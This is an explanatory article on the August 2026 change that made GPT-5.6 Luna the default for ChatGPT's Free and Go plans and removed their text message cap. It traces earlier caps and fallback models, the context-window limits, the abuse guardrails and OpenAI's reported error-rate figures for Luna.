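# What changed for Free and Go ChatGPT accounts in the August 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna update

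## The Free and Go plans and the announcement of 6 August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI changed the Free plan of its chatbot, ChatGPT, and Go, the cheapest paid plan. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, became the default on both. OpenAI also removed the limit on ordinary text messages and added a Think button that gives Luna more time on a hard question. Limits on file uploads, images, voice and other tools remained.

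### The two plans

Anyone with a ChatGPT account and no subscription is on the Free plan. Besides chat, the early December 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists web search, data analysis, file and image uploads, image creation and the use of GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. Several of these have their own limits.

Go is the plan one step above Free. OpenAI first sold it in India in August 2025, for 399 rupees a month according to the developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. OpenAI then expanded it to 170 more countries, and on 16 January 2026 made it available everywhere ChatGPT operates (*Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*, 2026). Go cost 8 dollars a month in the US, with local prices in some other markets. Plus cost 20 dollars at the time and Pro 200, and OpenAI has since added Pro tiers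 at 100 and 500 dollars. In January, Go mainly raised the Free plan's limits, with ten times as many messages, file uploads and images, and a longer memory. OpenAI bills the plan monthly, and subscribers can cancel at any time.

Both plans can carry advertising. On the day of the worldwide launch, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of ads on Free and Go for logged-in adults in the United States, and promised no ads on Plus, Pro or the business plans. OpenAI expected the ads to make several benefits possible, including "fewer usage limits". By mid-August, the ads appeared in a "sponsored" section below the chatbot's reply, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026).

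### How ChatGPT meters use

Every reply takes computing power, which costs money, and usage limits keep that cost down. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* therefore called the limits a reflection of inference costs, the costs of running a trained model. The examples below use the rules that applied shortly before the change to explain the terms for these limits. They come mainly from the mid-June 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

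ChatGPT uses the default model when the user has not chosen another. In June, the default was GPT-5.5 Instant for all logged-in users.

A message cap is the number of messages a user may send to a model in a set period, called the usage window. Go subscribers could send up to 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours. After that, a smaller and weaker "mini" version, called the fallback model, answered their messages until the limit reset. Free users had a five-hour window and a lower cap, which OpenAI could vary with demand.

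The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account in one conversation, including both the user's messages and the model's replies. Developers measure it in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page listed the Free plan's context window as 16,000 tokens, while its *Pricing* page listed 27,000 and put the user's share at about 12 pages of text. The user gets only a share because the system's instructions, any saved memories and the model's own working also take up room.

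A chat can therefore fill up within a few exchanges if the user pastes in long contracts, but it can go on much longer if the messages are one line each. Removing a message cap does not remove this limit on the length of a single chat. In the December version of its FAQ, OpenAI tells Free users who see the notice that a chat is full that they can start a new one right away. With a message cap, they would have to wait.

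Reasoning time is how long the model works on a problem before it answers. A question about the capital of Peru needs almost none, but comparing two loans with different fees and repayment dates may well benefit from more. Axios noted in *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* that higher reasoning effort makes a task take longer and uses up a user's limits faster.

### The GPT-5.6 models in July 2026

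OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026 after staggering the release at the US government's request, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and most affordable.

At launch, OpenAI charged outside developers 30 dollars per million tokens of output from Sol, 15 from Terra and 6 from Luna. A 300-word answer is about 400 tokens, so its text would cost a developer roughly a quarter of a cent from Luna and 1.2 cents from Sol. These are selling prices, not OpenAI's own costs, but the five-to-one ratio matters for a service that, by OpenAI's count, a billion people use every week.

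In July, OpenAI gave Free and Go users a GPT-5.6 model, Terra, in two separate parts of ChatGPT: Work, an agent that carries out longer tasks such as preparing a presentation, and Codex, a tool for writing software. Their ordinary chats stayed on the older default model.

| Where, in July 2026 | Free and Go | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort and above |
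| Work and Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | A choice of Sol, Terra and Luna |

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the launch of Work on the web and on phones excluded Free and Go, so people on those plans needed the desktop app to use Terra. Luna was not available in ordinary chats on any plan. Paying users could select it in Work and Codex, and developers could build on it.

In a name such as GPT-5.6 Luna, the number marks the generation and the word (Sol, Terra or Luna) marks the size, so "Luna" alone does not identify a model. In an entry dated 7 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that Free and Go would start to receive GPT-6 Luna the next day, but the company's help pages from November and early December name GPT-5.6 Luna for both plans.

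### The announcement and the rollout

OpenAI announced the change on Thursday 6 August in a post titled *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The second half of the headline mentions the expansion for free users, but much of the post is about Sol. Plus and Pro subscribers received an updated version of that model, tuned for more focused and reliable answers, and a slider for choosing how much thought goes into each answer. The part about free users is short, and the post mentions Go only near the end, in the paragraph on availability. A subscriber who skimmed the post could easily have missed that the new rules also covered Go.

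The paid plans got their update on the day of the announcement. Luna was to become the default for Free and Go "this week", which means by Sunday 9 August. Unlimited text chats and the Think button were to follow "next week", the week beginning Monday 10 August. Both were to be subject to what OpenAI calls abuse guardrails, which are checks that can restrict an account for misuse even where no message cap applies.

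Headlines reported the change a few days before it reached the app. On 8 August, Notebookcheck warned in *ChatGPT free users get unlimited chats, but not until next week* that unlimited chats were not yet available in the app and that only the paid side had changed so far.

OpenAI listed Think for Free and Go users on the web in its release notes of 14 August, the Friday of the promised week. The notes have no separate entry for the day Luna took over or the day the message cap came off, so from the notes alone, those two steps can be dated only to the announced weeks.

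OpenAI said it wanted more people to have its latest models, and cited an internal test in which Luna made factual errors in far fewer answers than GPT-5.5 Instant. It did not explain how it could afford to drop the cap. Engadget guessed at a large fall in the cost of running the models, citing a report in The Information that a breakthrough was close. The Next Web, in *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*, interpreted the change as a move to keep users from leaving for Claude, Gemini and other free rivals. Advertising may also be part of the reason, given what OpenAI wrote about ads and usage limits in January. These explanations are all inferences. The firmest public fact is that OpenAI opened unlimited use on the cheapest model in the family.

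The Next Web also raised the concern that ending the cap removes one thing that could interrupt a very long session. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that excessive chatbot use has harmed vulnerable people, including minors. According to the announcement, OpenAI trained the model to avoid romantic roleplay with users it believes are under 18 and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. These measures do not limit how long a teenager can chat with the model.

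### Errors in the early coverage

Most outlets matched the models to the right plans. On the day of the announcement, for example, MacRumors reported in *Free ChatGPT Users Get Unlimited Text Chats and GPT-5.6 Luna* that Luna was for Free and Go and the Sol update was for Plus and Pro. However, two mistakes were published, and readers searching for the change may still find them.

One error was that free users would get Sol. *ChatGPT Gets Unlimited Free Chats and Smarter GPT-5.6 Sol* (Torres, 2026) named Sol as the free plan's new default in both its headline and its text. The error most likely came from OpenAI's own headline, which puts Sol first. No version of the rollout gave Sol to free users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in the version from about 19 November, states that Free and Go have no access to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the Think button also runs on Luna.

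The Next Web made the opposite mistake, writing that Luna was replacing GPT-5.5 Instant as the default "for all users". On Plus and Pro, Sol took over both the quick answers and the slower, more considered ones. The same article said the Sol slider would arrive the following week, but subscribers could start using it on 6 August.

In a guide published later in the month, Engadget wrote that free accounts could use only Luna and that Terra required a subscription or payment at developer prices. Luna was the only model in a free user's ordinary chats, but OpenAI had given Free and Go users access to Terra in Codex in July and still listed it for them there in November.

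## Message caps and fallback models before August 2026

Before August 2026, Free and Go users who reached the message cap could usually keep chatting, but only with a smaller fallback model. OpenAI changed the caps several times between 2024 and 2026, and for part of that period it did not say how many messages the Free plan allowed.

### What happened at the cap

OpenAI capped the number of messages, so a one-line question used as much of the allowance as a three-paragraph one. OpenAI did not explain on its June 2026 help page when a usage window started.

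According to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026), a guide from a website that offers AI courses, the window began with the user's first message and ended five hours later. In *New limitation for ChatGPT (free tier)?*, a thread on a software forum, Rosika quoted a notice from the period when GPT-4o was the default, which gave the reset time as 9:06 PM. A reset at six minutes past the hour fits the guide's account because it suggests that ChatGPT timed the window from the user's own messages rather than from fixed hours of the day.

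For example, a Go subscriber in June 2026 who started at 9:00 and reached the cap of 160 messages at 10:30 would have received answers from a mini model in the same chat until noon, when the limit reset and GPT-5.5 returned. A subscriber who sent only 100 messages that morning would have stayed on GPT-5.5.

Users could not choose the smaller fallback model, because OpenAI kept it out of the model picker, the menu where paying users select a model. They therefore could not send it their easy questions and save the default model for hard ones. The first messages in each window went to the default model regardless of topic. Someone who used up the allowance on recipe ideas might have only the smaller model left for a question about a rental contract an hour later. FreeAcademy therefore advised free users to ask their most important questions first and to combine several questions in one message.

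Users may not always have known that the model had changed. In its FAQ from the GPT-4o period, OpenAI promised to notify free users when they reached the limit. By February 2026, FreeAcademy was describing the switch as silent. OpenAI did not mention a notice on its help page in June.

### Whether the smaller model had its own cap

OpenAI's descriptions suggest that heavy users who reached the cap moved to a weaker model and could keep chatting. OpenAI explained in *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, from May 2024, that ChatGPT would switch to an older model, GPT-3.5, "so users can continue their conversations". A second cap, on the smaller model, would eventually have forced heavy users to stop, but OpenAI didn't mention one there or in the June 2026 rules for Go and Plus.

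The rules for GPT-5 in August 2025 are more informative because they included both a limit that switched users to another model and one that cut off access. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* cites an OpenAI support document for these rules. After users reached the GPT-5 cap, their chats would continue with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 Thinking, the version for harder questions, had a weekly limit on the Plus plan, and subscribers who reached it could not use that model. OpenAI stated this hard stop explicitly but did not list one for GPT-5 mini.

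There is less evidence that Free accounts switched to the mini after reaching their limit. On its June 2026 help page, OpenAI described the switch under Plus and Go but not under Free. In its 6 July release notes, OpenAI described a new mini as the fallback for users who hit their GPT-5.5 Instant limits, and it made no exception for Free accounts. But it never promised unlimited use of the mini. On its June pricing page, OpenAI listed messages on the Free plan as "Limited", which could refer to the default model or to all models together. FreeAcademy called the mini unlimited but gave no source.

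Rosika also reported reaching the GPT-4o limit one day and getting a message to try again later, with no other model on offer. According to OpenAI's FAQ at the time, free users could continue with GPT-4o mini. Later in the same thread, Rosika received the notice with the 9:06 reset time, and GPT-4o mini answered from then on. The lockout may have been a fault or a short-lived experiment. Rosika may also not have been signed in at first, since another user in the thread saw an option to switch models only after signing in. This one case is weak evidence about 2026, but it suggests that the fallback did not always work as OpenAI described.

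On balance, users who reached a cap could keep sending messages but were switched to a weaker model, though there may have been a second, unpublished limit on very heavy use. For most free users, the August 2026 update would therefore have changed which model answered more than how much they could write.

The abuse guardrails predate the August change. In June 2026, OpenAI's terms prohibited automated data extraction, account sharing and reselling access. OpenAI promised to notify users whose access it restricted and to restore access if it found no violation.

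### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI began giving free users access to GPT-4o, then its newest flagship model, in May 2024. It did not publish a specific message limit, but said the limit would depend on "usage and demand" and that Plus subscribers would get up to five times as many messages as free users. In the FAQ that Rosika later quoted, the limit applied over a five-hour window. By then, GPT-4o mini had replaced GPT-3.5 as the fallback model.

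The Free plan's first fixed message cap came with GPT-5 in August 2025 and allowed ten messages every five hours. BGR reported the cap, citing OpenAI's support document. Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits*, published the day after the launch, gave the same number and added that GPT-5 mini would answer after users reached the cap, until it reset. PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users* also gave ten and noted that the earlier GPT-4o limit had been unspecified.

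These outlets were probably all repeating the same OpenAI document, so their agreement adds little to BGR's report. But BGR identified its source and none of the others contradicted its report, so the figure of ten is reliable for August 2025.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew the old message limit for Free users, so the new one may not have been lower. But it was low, and Android Authority said it was very easy to hit.

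Plus subscribers started with 80 GPT-5 messages every three hours, and many complained. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced higher limits, and BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that the Plus cap would double to 160. OpenAI later gave Go subscribers the same cap. Free users don't seem to have received a comparable increase. Android Authority still listed their cap as ten messages after OpenAI had revised the choice of models for paying subscribers.

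### GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and the "no limits" offer on Go

OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. The Free plan's cap apparently stayed at ten messages every five hours, but the evidence is weaker than for August 2025. The January 2026 figure comes from thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai chatgpt go global release* (2026), which looks like an unofficial copy of a report in The Verge, and the February figure comes from FreeAcademy.

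The rules for Go are harder to reconstruct. In January 2026, OpenAI advertised the plan's tenfold message allowance with the words "so you can keep chatting with no limits on GPT‑5.2 Instant". These claims conflict, because ten times a cap of ten messages is still a cap, of 100. The apparent copy of the Verge report includes a guess of 100 messages over an unknown number of hours, based on the same multiplication.

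Third-party guides also disagreed about Go's limits. In February, FreeAcademy listed GPT-5.2 Instant as unlimited on Go. In March, Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026) described the plan as roomier than Free but "still not unlimited". By June, Go had its cap of 160 messages. The release notes for the months in between have no entry announcing the cap, so when it first applied to Go is uncertain.

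For anyone who bought Go in January because of the words "no limits," the unlimited text chats OpenAI announced in August restored roughly what they had originally paid for.

### The rules in June 2026

GPT-5.5 Instant became the default for everyone on 5 May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) covers the model's accuracy and style at length but does not mention message caps. Paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three more months through a settings menu, while free users moved to the new model.

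The June help page is the best record of the caps that followed. For Free accounts, OpenAI did not say how many messages the five-hour window allowed, not even a typical figure or a guaranteed minimum. The limit could vary by market, system conditions, abuse-prevention guardrails and the user's own usage. Free users in different countries might therefore have different limits, and one person might get fewer messages on a busy day than on a quiet one.

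The $8 Go plan had the same fixed cap of 160 messages in ordinary text chat as the $20 Plus plan, but Plus included more of other features, such as reasoning.

The pricing page from the same month was vaguer. OpenAI listed "Limited messages" for Free and "More messages" for Go, without specifying there that one plan had a fixed cap and the other a variable one.

Some third-party guides continued to list a fixed message limit for free users. FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free vs Plus vs Pro* (2026), in a list of "exact" limits for May 2026, still gave ten messages every five hours. That may have been correct at the time, because OpenAI's help page with the variable limit dates from June. But the list was for GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI began replacing on 5 May. FreeAcademy's February guide also called the fallback model "GPT-5.2 Mini", while OpenAI's release notes show that it was GPT-5 Instant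 Mini until April. Guides like these can suggest what to look for on OpenAI's pages, but they are poor evidence for the limit in a particular month.

Readers who check OpenAI's page can also misread the number. In the June version, "10 messages every 5 hours" refers to Go subscribers who had switched on the Thinking feature, not to ordinary chats on the Free plan.

The variable limit was closer to OpenAI's approach in 2024 than to the rules for GPT-5. A fixed, published limit for free users seems to have been the exception, lasting from August 2025 until some time before mid-June 2026.

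### The smaller models that took over

Three mini models served in turn as the fallback during the GPT-5 period. The first was GPT-5 Instant Mini, presumably the model that news reports in August 2025 called GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.3 Instant Mini replaced it on 9 April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini followed on 6 July.

OpenAI updated the fallback models later than the default. It retired the full-size GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept GPT-5 Instant Mini for another eight weeks. In March, users who reached the cap on the new GPT-5.3 Instant therefore dropped to a model from the previous August's generation. There was a smaller gap after 5 May, when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default but the fallback remained a GPT-5.3 model for two months.

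In June, the "mini version" on OpenAI's help page was a generation older than GPT-5.5, so users who hit the limit were switched to an older model as well as a smaller one. OpenAI closed the generation gap on 6 July, about five weeks before the week in which it had promised unlimited text chats.

It is difficult to say how much worse the answers became. OpenAI described GPT-5.3 Instant Mini as more natural in conversation than the previous mini, with stronger writing. It said that GPT-5.5 Instant Mini was better at following what a user wanted as a chat developed, and made fewer factual errors. The release notes compare each model with the mini before it and give no scores, so they do not show how far either fell short of the full-size default. FreeAcademy found the mini's answers shorter and less detailed, but did not describe any test.

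From 18 March 2026, another small model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered Free and Go users who selected Thinking. It was also the fallback for other subscribers who reached their GPT-5.4 Thinking limit. It was not the fallback for ordinary chats.

### What the caps allowed in a day

OpenAI's published limits for text messages applied over periods of hours, although The Next Web's August headline announced the end of a "daily limit" on free chats. A user could reach the cap in the morning and have the default model back by lunch. Multiplying the cap by the number of windows a user could start in 24 hours gives a daily maximum.

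A cap of ten messages every five hours allowed up to 50 messages a day, because a user who began at midnight could start new windows at 5:00, 10:00, 15:00 and 20:00. A cap of 160 messages every three hours allowed up to 1,280 a day over eight windows, and the original Plus cap of 80 allowed 640. These limits applied only to the default model, since the mini could keep answering after a user reached the cap.

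Over a 16-hour waking day, the same method gives at most 40 messages on the Free plan under the August 2025 rules and 960 on Go under the June 2026 rules. To reach these totals, a user would have to return promptly every time a window resets.

Free users were more likely than Go subscribers to notice the caps. A Go subscriber had to send a message about every 67 seconds for three hours to use up 160. Few people type and read that fast for so long, although someone playing a word game or practising short phrases in Spanish might. A free user had ten messages per five hours, or one every half hour, and could use them all in a single conversation about a job application. If that conversation took ten minutes, the smaller model would have answered any further messages for the remaining four hours and fifty minutes.

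This calculation cannot be done for Free accounts in June 2026 because OpenAI did not publish the message limit. The limit varied and may have been above or below the old ceiling of 50, so 50 cannot be used instead.

The table lists the rules by date. Each date is one for which there is evidence of the rule, which may have started earlier. The figures for the Free message caps in January and March 2026 come from third parties, not OpenAI.

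| Date | Plan | Default model | Messages per window | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Free | GPT-4o | Variable, no number published; a later FAQ gave a 5-hour window | GPT-3.5, later GPT-4o mini |
| August 2025 | Free | GPT-5 | 10 per 5 hours | GPT-5 mini |
| January 2026 | Free | GPT-5.2 Instant | 10 per 5 hours (third-party figure) | GPT-5 Instant Mini |
| January 2026 | Go | GPT-5.2 Instant | Advertised as "no limits" | None stated for Go |
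| March 2026 | Free | GPT-5.3 Instant | 10 per 5 hours (third-party figure) | GPT-5 Instant Mini; GPT-5.3 Instant Mini from 9 April |
| March 2026 | Go | GPT-5.3 Instant | Unclear | As on Free, if a cap applied |
| June 2026 | Free | GPT-5.5 Instant | Variable, no number published; 5-hour window | GPT-5.3 Instant Mini; GPT-5.5 Instant Mini from 6 July |
| June 2026 | Go | GPT-5.5 Instant | 160 per 3 hours | GPT-5.3 Instant Mini; GPT-5.5 Instant Mini from 6 July |

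## What "unlimited text chats" covers

The August update removed only the cap on ordinary text messages. OpenAI did not promise that a single chat could be any length, and it can still restrict accounts it suspects of misuse.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI offered free users "unlimited text chats" at the top of its announcement and mentioned no conditions there. The qualifier "subject to abuse guardrails" appeared only near the end, in brackets straight after the mention of the Think button, so a reader could take it to apply to Think alone. In the 31 October version of its help page about models, OpenAI applied the guardrails directly to text chats.

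OpenAI worded its promise most exactly in the last paragraph of the announcement, where it wrote that free users could keep text chats going "without a rate limit", meaning without a message cap. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users*, people would no longer have to wait for the limit to reset.

By October, OpenAI had added the word "everyday". The 8 October version of its *What is ChatGPT Go?* uses the phrase "unlimited everyday text chats" for both plans. OpenAI's FAQ for the Free plan used nearly the same words on 26 November, but by 2 December OpenAI had changed them to "everyday text messages". The December wording is clearer because the old cap counted messages, not chats.

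OpenAI does not define "everyday". Most of these pages list tools with separate limits soon after the phrase, so "everyday" probably means typed conversation that uses none of those tools. Nothing in OpenAI's wording suggests that it excludes specialist subjects such as tax law.

Someone who sends 300 short messages in a day, spread over a dozen chats, is therefore using what OpenAI offered. Someone who tries to write a whole novel in one chat will run out of room but can start another. Using a script to send messages breaks OpenAI's terms, even if it sends only a few.

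The promise does not cover speed either. On its June pricing page, OpenAI said Free plan response times were limited by bandwidth and availability, and an unofficial copy of the page from 13 November has the same entry. In the October version of its Go page, OpenAI also reserved the right to impose "temporary restrictions during high demand". That sentence is about the plan as a whole, and OpenAI does not specify whether they can affect text chats or only tools such as image creation.

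OpenAI can also withdraw the offer. Its December FAQ warned that the Free plan's limits can change over time. This has already happened to Go subscribers. iDrop News' *OpenAI Breaks the $20 Barrier with New ChatGPT Go Tier* took January's "no limits" offer to mean unlimited requests, but by June the plan had a cap. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) promises at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that seriously disadvantage users, but the terms do not set message allowances, so that promise would not obviously apply if a cap returned.

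### Abuse guardrails

OpenAI has not explained how it detects abuse, but it has published the rules that the guardrails enforce. The terms in force since 1 January 2026 forbid automated extraction, account sharing, resale and getting around rate limits. The rule on rate limits still matters for the tools that have them. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate version of the terms.

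These rules matter more now that the cap is gone. Developers who build a product on Luna pay OpenAI for every token, while a Free account costs nothing. A homework app that secretly passed its customers' questions through a few Free accounts would have quickly hit the old cap, but now only the guardrails would stop it. On its June help page, OpenAI said that using ChatGPT to power a third-party service is a violation.

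OpenAI's account sharing policy limits each account to the person who created it, so two flatmates should not share a login. The account's creator can use it on several devices, such as a phone and a laptop.

OpenAI doesn't state how many messages would trigger the guardrails, either in its terms or in its help pages on these limits. The pricing page requires use to be "reasonable", and the guidance on account warnings lists "excessive or abnormal usage patterns" as an example of misuse, without giving a figure. Most of the published rules concern how people use an account rather than how much, so someone who types every message by hand is unlikely to have a problem, though OpenAI could still treat volume alone as "excessive".

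One complaint suggests that OpenAI may sometimes limit people who aren't abusing the service. In *ChatGPT Pro*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's community forum, a subscriber to the expensive Pro plan reported being temporarily limited despite paying for unlimited access. The subscriber denied any automated use and said they had only been asking GPT-5 Pro to fix code. They guessed that bad answers had forced them to send extra prompts, which OpenAI's system then treated as abuse. This is one person's account, and it concerns a different plan and a much more expensive model.

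A restriction is different from a tool limit, which users can reach without doing anything wrong. When Free users reach the limit on creating images, for example, ChatGPT shows when they can try again. If a user triggers the guardrails, OpenAI may impose a temporary restriction and notify the user in ChatGPT. It may also send a warning, which does not suspend the account, but further violations can lead to permanent deactivation. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* draws the same distinction for Pro subscribers, whose accounts are not restricted just because they have used up a model's allowance.

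Users who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal through its support team. For a deactivated account, OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs and any relevant details about how the person used it. It also asks for the dates if someone else may have broken into the account. Support cannot reset an ordinary usage limit, but it can investigate a miscount.

By 31 October, OpenAI's models help page no longer included the June promise to restore access if OpenAI found no violation. The terms still allow users to appeal a suspension but set no deadline for OpenAI's reply.

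### Files, long pastes and web searches

Unlimited text chats do not cover messages with a photo or a PDF. OpenAI has kept separate limits on uploads since the announcement, so The Next Web described the free messages as "text-only".

OpenAI does not specify whether follow-up questions about an uploaded file count as everyday text. If a tenant on the Free plan uploads a lease and then types ten questions about it, the lease uses part of the upload allowance, and the questions might too. The unofficial November copy of the pricing page lists "Limited messages with uploads" for the Free plan, which could mean only the message that includes the file or every later message that uses it.

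A long paste can become a file without the user intending it. According to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT has converted any paste of more than 10,000 characters on Free and Go into an attachment since 22 June 2026. That is roughly 1,700 words in English. OpenAI said it did this to keep the message box tidy and to stop one large paste from using up the whole context window. Users can click "Show in text field" to turn the attachment back into text before sending it.

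OpenAI does not specify whether these automatic attachments count towards the upload limit, which its *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* sets at three files a day for Free users. ChatGPT does treat them as files in at least one other respect. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT converts pasted text to file attachment*, a user complained that text they had only pasted was appearing as saved files in their Library, ChatGPT's file storage.

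A Free user with a long document is therefore safest putting the text back in the message box or pasting it in parts of fewer than 10,000 characters each. Either way, the text takes up room in the chat.

Web search is probably unlimited in practice, although OpenAI has not said so. In its December FAQ, OpenAI listed search as a Free plan feature but did not include it among the tools with separate limits, which were data analysis, file and image uploads, and image creation. Engadget also left search out of its August list of limited features. On the June pricing page, search was marked "Yes" for the Free plan, while data analysis and file uploads were marked "Limited". Search may still be limited, because OpenAI said in the announcement that it was keeping limits on "other tools" and did not name them all.

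### Custom GPTs and signed-out use

On the Free plan, chats with custom GPTs have their own limit, even if they contain only text. In the December FAQ, OpenAI told Free users who reach that limit to wait until the time shown in the message. It did not publish the number of messages the limit allows. A Free user who practises Italian with a language-tutor GPT may have to stop, but can then ask Luna to act as the tutor in an ordinary chat.

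The December wording of the FAQ makes clear that GPTs have a limit on Free accounts, but the wording a week earlier was more confusing. On 26 November, OpenAI wrote that use of GPTs "follows your current Free tier model limit". Because it had removed the message limit on ordinary text chats more than three months before, readers could have concluded that GPTs were unlimited too, although the same page included a picture of a notice about a daily limit for GPTs. OpenAI does not give a corresponding rule for Go in that FAQ, but its October Go page made access to custom GPTs subject to "current feature availability".

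People can also use ChatGPT without signing in, but OpenAI has not said whether they get unlimited messages. Its promise mentioned only Free and Go users. The only rule for signed-out users on its October models page was that they could not use GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate help page, OpenAI limits them to one conversation at a time and warns that some may have to log in before they can send anything, depending on their location or network.

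ChatGPT's rules on WhatsApp suggest that signed-out users may have lower limits. When ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area in July, people could use it without an account, but OpenAI gave higher limits to those who linked one. That was before the August update, and WhatsApp may have had its own rules. Still, signing in is the safer choice for anyone who wants to rely on unlimited text.

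### How long one chat can get

A user may see the notice "Context window full" or "Chat memory full" after a long conversation. Both mean that the chat has no room for more text. Neither notice refers to saved memories, and deleting them or clearing other chats does not help.

The user can start a new chat or, if the notice includes an upgrade offer, pay for a higher plan and continue in the same one. OpenAI sometimes offers to begin the new chat with a summary of the old one. The summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of a draft, so OpenAI recommends pasting in any passage the user wants to keep working on. The user can still read the old chat.

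If a new chat with a summary fills up after a few messages, OpenAI advises starting another one without the summary. If the notice appears after a single short message in a new chat, the service may have a fault, and users can check OpenAI's status page.

How much text fits on the Free plan is uncertain because OpenAI published two different limits in June. Its pricing page listed 27,000 tokens on 10 June and 22 June, while its help page listed 16,000 on 16 June. A change in the limit is unlikely to explain the difference, since OpenAI would have had to lower it and raise it again within 12 days.

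The 27,000-token figure is the better one to use, because OpenAI explained what it included. It is the total window, and the user gets only part of it, about 12 pages, or about 8,000 tokens at 500 words a page. The help page's figure of 16,000 matches neither number. It may have measured something different, or the page may have been out of date.

The August update does not seem to have enlarged the context window. OpenAI had removed context sizes from its models help page by 31 October, but an unofficial November copy of its pricing page still lists 27,000 tokens and about 12 pages for the Free plan. That copy should be treated with some caution because, unlike OpenAI's help pages, it lists GPT-6 Luna as the Free plan's model. Go has a larger window than Free, but OpenAI's October Go page does not give its size.

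Business Today (2026) reported, in an article about the changes for free users, that Luna supports a context window of up to 1,050,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* confirms this figure for developers who pay to build on the model, but it is about 39 times the Free plan's total in ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore chose to give the Free plan a much shorter window than the model can handle.

### Forty messages in one evening

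The end of the cap affected Free users more than Go subscribers. Suppose one user on each plan sends 40 text messages between 7 and 11 p.m., and neither has used ChatGPT earlier that day.

Under the June 2026 rules, the Go subscriber would have received all 40 replies from the default model. The cap was 160 messages every three hours, and the subscriber would have sent only 30 in the first three hours.

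The result for the Free user depends on the cap, which OpenAI did not publish in June. Under the last known fixed cap, ten messages every five hours, the user would have reached the limit before 8 p.m. The next window would not have opened until midnight, so the smaller fallback model would have written the other 30 replies. With a cap of 25, the fallback would have written 15 replies, and with a cap of 40 or more, it would have written none.

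| Plan and rules | Replies from the default model | Replies from the fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Free, with a cap of 10 messages per 5 hours | 10 | 30 |
| Free, with the variable cap of June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Go, with the June 2026 cap of 160 messages per 3 hours | 40 | 0 |
| Free or Go, since the August 2026 update | 40 | 0 |

With the ten-message cap, the update would have changed which model generated three quarters of the Free user's replies. Removing the cap would have made no difference to the Go subscriber that evening, although the default model was new.

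The Free user could still run out of room by keeping everything in one chat. Forty exchanges with 50-word questions and 300-word answers come to about 18,700 tokens, more than the 16,000 listed on OpenAI's June help page. They would fit within 27,000 only if the system's instructions, memories and reasoning took up less than about 8,300. Starting a second chat halfway through the evening would avoid the problem.

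## GPT-5.6 Luna as the default model

Although Luna is the smallest GPT-5.6 model, in OpenAI's tests it made fewer factual errors and gave better answers to health questions than GPT-5.5 Instant, the default it replaced. But its improvement on everyday topics was smaller than the figure OpenAI advertised, and it did worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm.

### Factual errors

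OpenAI tested the models on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol.

These are relative reductions, so the benefit to a user depends on how often GPT-5.5 Instant was wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers contained an error. A 62% reduction would bring that down to about 8, which is one fewer bad answer in about every 8 questions. If only 5 of every 100 contained an error, the same reduction would bring that down to about 2, which is one fewer bad answer in about every 32 questions.

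OpenAI did not give the starting error rate in its announcement. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card describing OpenAI's tests and safeguards for the new models, charts the error rates, but its text gives only the reductions. The charted rates do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in daily use, because OpenAI picked prompts on which its models were especially likely to make mistakes.

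OpenAI tested Luna on three sets of prompts. Luna reduced the error rate by over 60% on high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions, which is almost certainly where the 62% figure comes from. The reduction was about 30% on fact-heavy prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, and about the same on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. For everyday questions, such as the history of a town or the size of a fridge, 30% is probably the better guide.

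The gap between Luna and Sol is also wider on those two sets. Sol reduced errors by roughly 60% on all three. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 20 of 100 answers, Luna would make them in about 14 and Sol in about 8. The announcement's figures of 62% and 68% make the free model look much closer to the paid one.

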